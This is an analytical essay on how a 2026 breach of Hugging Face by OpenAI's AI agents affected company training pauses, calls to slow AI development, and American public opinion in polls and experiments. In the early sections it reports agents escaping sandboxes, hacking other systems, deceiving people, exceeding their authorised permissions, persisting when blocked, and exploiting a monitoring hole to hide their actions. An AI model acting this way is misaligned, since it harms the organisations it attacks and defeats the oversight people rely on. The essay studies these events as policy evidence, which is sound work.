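OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks after it happened. Until then, people outside the company could not tell whether the pause was still on. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood reported that an earlier review had found more holes in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had closed every hole that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

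OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, went further than any of the pauses by proposing that developers should be required to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. A full safety case, a structured argument like those aviation and nuclear engineers produce, remained an aspiration. Training restarted three days later.

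Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it too had stopped some work, halting cyber evaluations involving outside parties and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

GPT-6.1 Astra differs from the other cases because OpenAI held back a finished model. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held it back. But development continued, and by December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved AISI's Zero Energy range. Inc. Russia mentions reports in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was also late, and notes that OpenAI had not linked any delay to the incidents. If customers get a more capable version a few months later, holding back one version has little effect on capability.

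### Were these good warnings?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. The breach met some of campaigners' conditions for such an event more fully than others.

Responsibility for the incident was about as clear as it could be, because the developer itself announced that its models were responsible and published extracts of their reasoning. The timing was also good, because the agents were capable enough to alarm experts but people could still switch them off.

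The incident was much less visceral, and even Hugging Face's customers lost almost nothing. KEYT reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", but he had more reason than most people to take it personally.

Most voters had probably never imagined hundreds of AI agents dividing up the work of a break-in, but researchers had seen milder versions of this behavior for years. Also in July, OpenAI described another model, built to work for long periods, that often kept trying when its sandbox blocked it. Earlier models would have stopped and reported back. The breach wasn't sudden inside the company either, since it had been building since May.

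Cappelen and colleagues had in mind an accident that no small change to the system would have prevented. In August, OpenAI could say that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented the first escape. That was harder to say after 20 September, when an agent escaped from a system that the company had spent two months strengthening. The second escape did far less harm than the first but led to a wider pause. This fits the finding by DeLeo and colleagues about accumulated experience, although two incidents at one company are weak evidence. OpenAI's models had also become better at hacking between the two escapes, which would justify more caution by itself.

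The breach may also have made people quicker to blame AI for other things. When technical failures hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation regulator in November, the homeland security secretary repeated a contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible, though he had also said he was 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators found ordinary causes, such as a router installation and a software bug. False alarms like this could keep AI risk in the news or teach people to ignore it.

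In response to the attacks, some people in the industry wanted better open tools for defence, as Nvidia's alliance showed, while others wanted frontier development to slow down. In early December, a new group called Irreplaceable started a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development. By then, the companies had already stopped and restarted. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) treats the agents' attacks as one reason for the growing pressure on Congress.

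### Why so little damage led to pauses

A company can pause its own training without waiting for a law or for agreement about what happened, and in these cases the companies also had the best evidence. These advantages remove most of the obstacles that usually prevent harm from leading to limits, but they don't explain why the companies wanted to pause.

Security is the simplest explanation for the pauses. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Continuing to train more capable hacking agents on that network would have been reckless even for a company that cared only about its own property. If security was the reason, the pauses should have ended once engineers fixed the security holes, and the September one did. Security does not explain as well why OpenAI delayed the largest run, which it did to get more evidence about the model's behaviour.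 A stronger sandbox also would not make GPT-6.1 Astra safe to sell, because customers would run it on their own systems, where an agent that oversteps its permissions is a defective product as well as a safety problem.

Fear of liability could have led to the same decisions. After July, OpenAI could not claim that another escape was unforeseeable, and carrying on as before would have hurt its defense in court. The penalties California is seeking are small, at $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger total. The state has also asked for an order that could change how OpenAI tests its models, which would probably matter more. The suit came after the pauses, so it can't have caused them, but OpenAI's lawyers presumably expected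 something like it.

If OpenAI had paused mainly for its reputation, it would have publicized the pauses more at the time. It revealed the two-week pause in August only afterward, and the public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper. OpenAI has since cited the pauses as evidence of caution, though, in its November account of how it manages risk. In answer to the lawsuit, it says that every large developer faces the same risks and that California has singled out one.

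Tan's model of the race helps explain what these motives have in common. In that model, a disaster that hurts both rivals equally gives neither a reason to stop. The Hugging Face breach did not hurt rivals equally. OpenAI lost control of its own network, answered to its own victims and faced the lawsuit alone, so the breach worked like a penalty that falls only on the careless developer. Such a penalty can make a company fix its sandboxes, but it gives the company much less reason to worry about a danger that would affect everybody.

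### Calls for a slower pace

Some people inside the companies wanted more than individual pauses. According to KEYT, the Hugging Face breach prompted *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 of the companies' employees signed in July. It asks for tools to slow development, which is a smaller request than a pause and may be why so many people were willing to sign while keeping their jobs.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that discussed a rival's accident. He warned that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that misbehaved in the same way might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That period starts in March 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast. Anthropic's own models had also broken into real organisations.

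The essay proposed three steps:

- independent evaluators would work inside the AI companies;
- the companies would coordinate the pace of their progress;
- governments would cooperate worldwide.

Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns.

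Zuckerberg had a point, since every pause so far had been one company's decision. But a company that pauses on its own also decides on its own when to resume, and it does so while watching its competitors. Outside evaluators might change this a little. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that restraint is easier when rivals can't hide their progress, and METR and Redwood had already found weaknesses at OpenAI that the company then had to fix. OpenAI has since announced a pilot that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or trade secrets.

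Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it wrote about its own pauses. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than a week after restarting its largest run. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, both during OpenAI's 11-day pause. The pause may have put OpenAI somewhat behind its competitors, but it was short, and nobody has shown that a company would pause for a year under the same competitive pressure.

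In February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic replaced a safety policy that had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is consistent with Amodei's essay, since someone who thinks it pointless to stop alone has good reason to ask everyone to slow down together. It also means that the public can't count on Anthropic to pause when it is at the front of a close race, which is where a dangerous model is most likely to appear.

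## What the public and experts say in surveys

Most American voters wanted AI development to slow down well before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. In July 2023, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reports that 72% wanted to slow AI development, 8% wanted to speed it up, and 86% thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

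Hardly anyone treated the danger of AI as urgent. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, fewer than one in 200 gave an answer related to advances in computers or technology, the category that includes AI. Politicians therefore risked little by ignoring the large majority who thought AI was dangerous. An incident that only persuaded more people of the danger would enlarge that majority, but politicians might go on ignoring it. An incident would matter more if it made people who already thought AI was dangerous start to care about the issue.

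### Opinion before July 2026

The Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. In November 2021 the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one, with 52% concerned and 9% excited (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*).

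Nearly all of that change had happened by August 2023, when 52% were more concerned than excited. (Pew simplified the question's wording after 2021 but treats the answers as one series.) So the public grew more concerned about AI in the months after ChatGPT came out, when people could try the technology themselves and no AI disaster had happened. Over the next three years, companies released far more capable models and criminals used them, but the concerned share stayed between 50% and 52%.

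The 2023 AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by a research group called the Sentience Institute, had similar results. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of Americans supported government regulation that slows AI development.

### Did the incidents change opinion?

Headlines about the many AI polls in the autumn of 2026 suggested that the American public was turning against AI. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55% called slowing AI development a good thing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not to stop it. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which a majority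 said AI was bad for society. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported that finding from a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

The table sets these beside earlier polls and shortens the questions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between the June and September rows.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
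| AIMS supplement | May–July 2023 | 1,099 adults | How is the pace of AI development? | 49% too fast, 30% fine, 3% too slow, 19% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov | 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Pew | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 adults | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% equally both |
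| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it down; very few would stop it completely |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Is AI's effect on society negative or positive? | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
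| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |
| AP-NORC | October 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast or too slowly? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Only a repeated question can show a change in opinion, and the best one available shows very little. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was the same, the margin on the change is about 4 points, so chance could explain the whole rise. August is also a poor baseline, because OpenAI had already admitted its agents' part in the breach on 21 July.

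Different questions can make a small change in opinion look large. In 2023, 49% of AIMS respondents said AI was developing too fast, compared with 64% of AP-NORC respondents in October 2026. But almost a fifth of the AIMS sample answered "not sure", and AP-NORC's three answer options gave undecided people almost no way to say so. Among AIMS respondents who gave an opinion, 60% said too fast, which reduces the rise from fifteen points to about four. The apparent fall in support for slowing down, from 72% who preferred it in 2023 to 55% who called it a good thing in 2026, is no more reliable, because the second question drew many more undecided answers.

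Even identically worded questions can get different answers. In spring 2023, 61.5% of AIMS respondents supported a ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel pleasure or suffer. Within about two months, 69.5% of a similar sample supported the same ban, in a questionnaire that focused more on risks to people. Anthis and colleagues think the surrounding questions, the timing or chance could explain the difference. This 8-point gap is more than twice the rise that Reuters/Ipsos measured.

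Poll results also depend on how respondents are recruited. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through panels that anyone can join, and concern about AI rose with age, from 41% of those under 35 to 73% of those over 64. The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, which used a randomly recruited panel, found the opposite pattern: 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or more. AP-NORC also found more worry among the young. The polls asked different questions, so recruitment may not fully explain the difference, but Roser excludes open panels altogether and gives an example of how they can mislead. In one open-panel poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

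There is no good evidence, then, that the incidents changed whether Americans view AI negatively or positively. The incidents may have made worried people more worried, which that simple split would not show. In October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". In a Quinnipiac University poll in September, 38% were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither question has earlier results for comparison.

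### What the November exit poll measured

Data centres do seem to have become more important to voters. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that, in an NBC News exit poll for the November 2026 midterm elections, 23% of voters called data centres a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" one. Together these groups made up 56% of voters, whereas the subject had barely registered in Gallup's question the year before.

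But Gallup asks people to name a problem themselves, whereas the exit poll named one and asked how much it mattered. Voters could call several issues a major factor, and the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise describes data centres as a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue.

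The larger difficulty is that it's unclear what voters had in mind. The law firm Crowell & Moring's note *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the 56% as voters moved by "AI and data centers". Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres, which people can oppose without having any view on whether AI is dangerous.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports on an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which people explained their opposition to data centres in their own words. Harm to the environment came up in 28% of answers, noise and other damage to the quality of life in 15%, and higher utility bills in 10%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. If the 56% in the exit poll had reasons in the same proportions, distrust of AI would have strongly influenced about 7% of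 all voters, and some of those would have been thinking of jobs or billionaires rather than dangerous models. This estimate is crude because people who give one reason in a survey may have others.

The timing also suggests that the breach was not the main cause of opposition, which was already high two months before the agents attacked anyone. In May, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Opposition was 65% in the August survey and 76% in the NBC exit poll, but these figures don't form a trend because the wording and the people polled changed each time.

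The election gave voters little chance to express a view on the safety of frontier models. Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) in five policy areas. The two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. On data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, so this was the only one of the five areas where the parties offered voters a clear choice.

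Still, fear of AI may have influenced votes indirectly, through opposition to data centres. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were the ones who opposed having a data centre nearby. A data centre is the one part of the AI industry that a town can see and refuse. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group called the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for fears about lost jobs, energy prices and the power of technology companies. The motive may matter less for AI development than the result, because turning away a data centre removes the same amount of computing power whether the town objects to noise or fears superintelligence.

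### Other causes of hostility

Fear of job loss is the strongest rival explanation. In June 2026, a month before the breach, half of Americans feared that they or someone in their household could eventually lose a job to AI, according to London Mercury's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways, and that this expectation was more closely linked to people's views of AI than age or party was. Workers who feel threatened may be readier to believe the worst about AI agents. It could equally be that people who already dislike AI expect it to do every kind of harm, including taking jobs.

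Distrust of the companies also predates the incidents. In 2023, 82% of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. In September 2026, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A breach by OpenAI's own agents fits what most people already thought of such companies, so it may have confirmed their views more than it surprised them.

The effect of the industry's own warnings is the hardest to separate from that of the breach. Reuters/Ipsos and CBS polled people within about a week of Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace, and days after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger of extinction. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that big AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Opponents of AI can use such calls to make their case, with little need for an accident. But Amodei's essay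 was about the Hugging Face breach, so the breach may have affected many voters indirectly, through the executives and researchers it had frightened.

### Which harms people fear most

The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll asked about several possible results of AI's growth. These are the shares of Americans who saw a "high risk" of each:

- AI hacking into secure computer systems: 73%
- the loss of many jobs: 65%
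- people losing the ability to make decisions without AI: 62%
- greater economic inequality: 54%
- human extinction: 33%

Hacking ranked first, with majorities in both parties. The survey took place three months after the most famous hack by AI agents, which may have raised the result, but without an earlier survey nobody can say by how much. The question also didn't specify whether a criminal told the AI to hack or the AI did it unprompted.

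In a CBS News survey, most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people will use models to harm others. The greater worry about misuse may weaken support for limits on development, because people can blame the users and call for policing them instead. But the two fears overlap, and someone who holds both could support limits on development as well as rules for users.

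In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 33% told ABC that the risk of extinction was high. Roser reads the 73% as a belief that the risk exists, which probably explains the difference, since a person can be concerned about something unlikely. Legislators may find the 33% more informative. More Democrats than Republicans saw a high risk of extinction (40% against 24%), but the parties differed more on economic inequality (66% against 36%).

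Some of these opinions are also loosely held. In the AIMS supplement, 48% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction and 57% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. These add up to 105%, so at least 5% of respondents agreed with both.

People are more positive about their own experience of AI. Although 57% told ABC News that AI is bad for society, 50% said it is good for them personally. A rule that let people keep the assistants they already use but blocked the next generation would be consistent with both answers.

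### How many people want a ban?

Some surveys find surprisingly high support for banning certain kinds of AI. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 63% supported banning AI that is smarter than humans, and 64% supported a worldwide ban on data centres large enough to train it. In late 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 58% already favoured a ban on sentient AI. That figure rose to 61.5% in the 2023 main survey, but the increase was not statistically significant after Anthis and colleagues adjusted for the number of questions they had compared.

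A ban on robot-human hybrids had even more support, at 72%. Nobody was about to build one, so part of the support for all these bans probably comes from a general unease about strange machines, and respondents also give up nothing by agreeing to a ban in a survey.

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey made people choose between a temporary ban and an alternative. The ban would have barred AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) shows that people's choices depended heavily on the alternative offered.

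| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |

Either 63% or 21% of voters want a ban, depending on the alternative offered. The institute supports safety standards and anyone could join its panel, so the exact numbers are somewhat suspect, but a 42-point gap is too large for the panel to explain. Support for keeping out local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with AI rules.

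This helps explain why CBS News found almost no support for stopping AI. Its respondents had the option of slowing AI down instead, and they also believed that AI would bring medical discoveries and that the United States must develop it faster than China. Reuters/Ipsos, by contrast, found that 73% thought safe development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% put staying ahead first. People seem to want both caution and a lead in AI, and to answer according to whichever the question brings to mind.

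The choice between standards and a ban matters more to a politician than the headline survey result. After an AI incident, a bill requiring safety standards would probably beat a bill to halt development. A halt would have a better chance if the incident happened at a company that had followed the standards, because voters might then feel they were choosing between a ban and nothing.

### Does fear lead to support for limits?

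People who think AI is riskier are much more likely to support limits on it. In the AIMS supplement, perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing AI and 0.64 with support for bans, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*).

They then compared people with similar backgrounds and similar trust in governments, companies and AI. People who perceived one standard deviation more risk (1.6 points on a scale from 1 to 7) supported slowing AI by about half a standard deviation more, and supported bans by slightly more than that. If this relationship were entirely causal, an incident that raised the average American's sense of risk by half a point would raise average support for slowing AI by about a quarter of a point, also on a scale from 1 to 7. That could decide a close vote, but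 it wouldn't change overall opinion much.

It may well be less than that, because the survey questioned each person only once. Somebody who dislikes AI will call it risky and support a ban, without either opinion causing the other.

In the full comparison, people who trusted governments more were more likely to support limits, and people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support slowing down. On its own, trust in government, measured by the same three questions, has almost no correlation with support for limits. People who trust one institution tend to trust the others, so the link appears only when comparing people with the same level of trust in companies and AI. If the link is real, low trust in government is a problem for anyone who wants limits now. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's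 handling of it.

People can fear military AI and still want more of it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States, Britain and five other European countries. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from analysing satellite pictures to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units with no human involved.

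That last use was the least popular in every country, but average support for it fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in Britain, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but it is 4.) The best predictor of support for military AI was believing that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on the use of force. People who agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less supportive of the fully autonomous system, but not of military AI as a whole.

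People who saw more danger in AI were slightly more willing to let armies use it, even for the autonomous weapon. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. One explanation is that people who think AI is powerful enough to be dangerous don't want their own army to go without it while others arm. Another is that some people think AI is important in both good and bad ways. The survey doesn't show which is right. If the first explanation is right, a frightening incident abroad could increase public support for the race that Tan describes.

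### Outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, about the same share as in Italy. The median across countries was 34%, and South Korea's figure was 16%. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 80% of Chinese respondents said AI products excited them, compared with 34% of Americans. Online samples in China lean towards educated people in cities, so the true gap may be smaller, but it is unlikely to disappear.

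Support for some regulation is much more uniform. A study by the accounting firm KPMG, which Axios summarised in 2023, found that 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary. Confidence that the government could regulate AI well varied far more, from 86% in China and 70% in India to 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain.

All of these surveys predate the 2026 incidents, so they can't show how people in other countries reacted. They do suggest that the same event could affect rival countries very differently. Pressure to slow down would probably be greatest in places like the United States, where people already distrust AI companies. Leaders there could cite the Chinese public's greater enthusiasm for AI as a reason not to slow down.

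### What experts expect

AI experts are more hopeful about AI than the public is. In surveys Pew published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a good effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The researchers disagreed about whether slower progress would be better. In September 2026, the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at over 10%, according to The Straits Times.

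Superforecasters, people with good records in forecasting tournaments, give much lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts. Superforecasters put the chance of a smaller catastrophe, in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, at about 2%, and experts put it at 12%. Both groups therefore thought a disaster on that scale would probably leave survivors, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares believe an AI able to kill that many people would kill everyone. The tournament ended before ChatGPT appeared, so its forecasts are old for this field. Nobody seems to have run a comparable tournament on the chance of a government-imposed pause.

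For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute later brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, to find out what would change their minds. The concerned participants were all experts in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They spent weeks reading each other's arguments and talking. At the end, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics, and neither group had moved much towards the other.

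The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would shift people's estimates. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. The figure is low partly because it averages over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each seems. An event that would greatly change a sceptic's estimate adds little to the average if the sceptic thinks it will never happen.

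A sceptic can become much more worried about AI and still disagree with the concerned group almost as much as before. If a severe escalation of AI harms raised a sceptic's estimate from 0.10% to 0.25%, the estimate would be two and a half times as high, but the concerned group's would still be 80 times higher. Kokotajlo defines a warning shot as events that make most sceptics much more worried about existential risk, and it would be hard to say whether a change like this qualifies.

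The two groups were much closer on the distant future. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, for example through extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery. The sceptics seem to doubt that the danger will come soon more than they doubt that it exists. Evidence that AI is improving faster than they expected might therefore change their minds more than a disaster caused by a weak system would.

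A sceptic can also support limits while still thinking catastrophe unlikely. A 0.12% chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people alive today would mean an expected loss of nearly ten million lives. Governments impose costly rules on aircraft and medicines to prevent far fewer deaths. A sceptic may reply that such a small probability is mostly guesswork, or that a ban would also cause deaths.

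## Experiments on what changes people's views

The effect of the Hugging Face breach can't be separated from that of other news in polls taken afterward. Experiments can isolate the effect of a message because researchers choose at random who sees it. This makes the groups alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference. But people in an experiment have to pay attention to the message, while many people outside it never hear of an incident. An experiment can therefore overstate how much an incident will change public opinion, even if it measures the message's effect correctly.

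### The breach as a message

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to testing the breach itself. Engagious, an American research firm, presented scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to record their reactions.

In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their sandbox, hacked others and tried to deceive people. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect". Participants stopped dismissing future catastrophes as scaremongering, and many were horrified.

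The summary's only measurement is the word "sizable". It includes no scores or number of participants, and the sponsor isn't named. Engagious wrote it as advice on building support for safety rules, so the sponsor probably wanted such rules.

Several other things changed between the rounds. Engagious replaced a weak argument, that AI makes people dumber, with a more successful one, that AI is dehumanising. The new script also admitted that the risks sound like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive. Two or three weeks of news had passed, and the participants may have been different people. Any of these could explain part of the improvement. Engagious could have ruled them out by showing the executives' warnings to a random half of the participants and the breach to the other half, on the same days and with an otherwise identical script.

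Most participants had not heard of the breach, which may help to explain why national polls moved so little.

Participants in the first round supported all six of the policies in the script, whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- risk testing by the Department of Energy;
- compulsory incident reports;
- an emergency off switch;
- tighter export controls on chips;
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing;
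- more local say over data centres.

The last of these could restrict the supply of computing power, but none would directly stop an American company from training a more capable model. So the tests don't show whether hearing about the breach makes people want to limit development.

### Warnings about jobs

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, report a much larger experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They filed their plan beforehand (preregistration), which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later. In October and November 2024, a random part of the sample read one of three versions of a statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, while a control group read nothing. The optimistic version predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic version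 predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows how each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
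| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced mobilization potential, although the paper's subtitle is *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*. The pessimistic statement increased the share of people who thought politicians should act, but not the share willing to sign anything.

Most people who said they would sign did not. About 43% of the whole sample said they would, but only about 3% then signed on the website. The question about intervention is also vague, because a politician who subsidises AI is intervening too. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulating technology companies.

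When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on policy views. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed, which may have made people forget a short text. But Hackenburg and colleagues saw the effects of political conversations fade too, so the effect of a single message probably doesn't last long even without such events.

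Using AI can affect people's views differently from being warned about it. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age British adults use generative AI. Using it made people more positive about the technology and no more worried about their own prospects, but it also increased their support for progressive social policies. People who like AI may still want the government to protect them from its effects.

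### News about extinction

Few studies have measured whether a message changes support for limiting AI development itself. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, asked 300 Americans whether AI laboratories should stop training models more capable than GPT-4 for at least six months. Each participant then read or watched one news item, such as a CNN interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and answered again. The share saying yes rose from 24% to 39%. The share supporting a government moratorium if the laboratories didn't pause quickly rose from 22% to 35%.

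These increases are large, but the study reported no control group. People who answer the same question twice, with a warning in between, can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and a commenter on the study pointed out that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated. Only about 50 people saw each item, so the estimate of 54% support for a laboratory pause after a CNBC item could be off by about 14 points either way. Support fell in one of the Fox News groups. The Observatory also didn't report whether anyone still held the new opinion a month later.

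### Which rules people prefer

In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people pairs of proposals and vary the features of each at random to measure how much each feature affects their choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war.

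The purpose of the regulation mattered most. People chose proposals meant to protect them from AI harms about 56% of the time, and those meant to promote innovation about 44% of the time. They also preferred rules made by governments to those made by technology firms, and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 percentage points each. Since the effects roughly add up, people would choose even the most popular combination only about 59% of the time.

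The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China it was small enough that it could be due to chance. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference between the two. This is a problem for any worldwide limit, which would need these two countries most.

People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the proposals at random but not people's sense of risk, so this doesn't establish that a frightening incident would strengthen that preference. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, though excluding them made the preferences slightly stronger.

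None of the proposals would have limited or halted development. A promise to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" is easy to support when it doesn't mention what anyone would have to give up. The study is good evidence that people want protective rules, but not that they would accept slower progress to get them.

### Personal harms or extinction?

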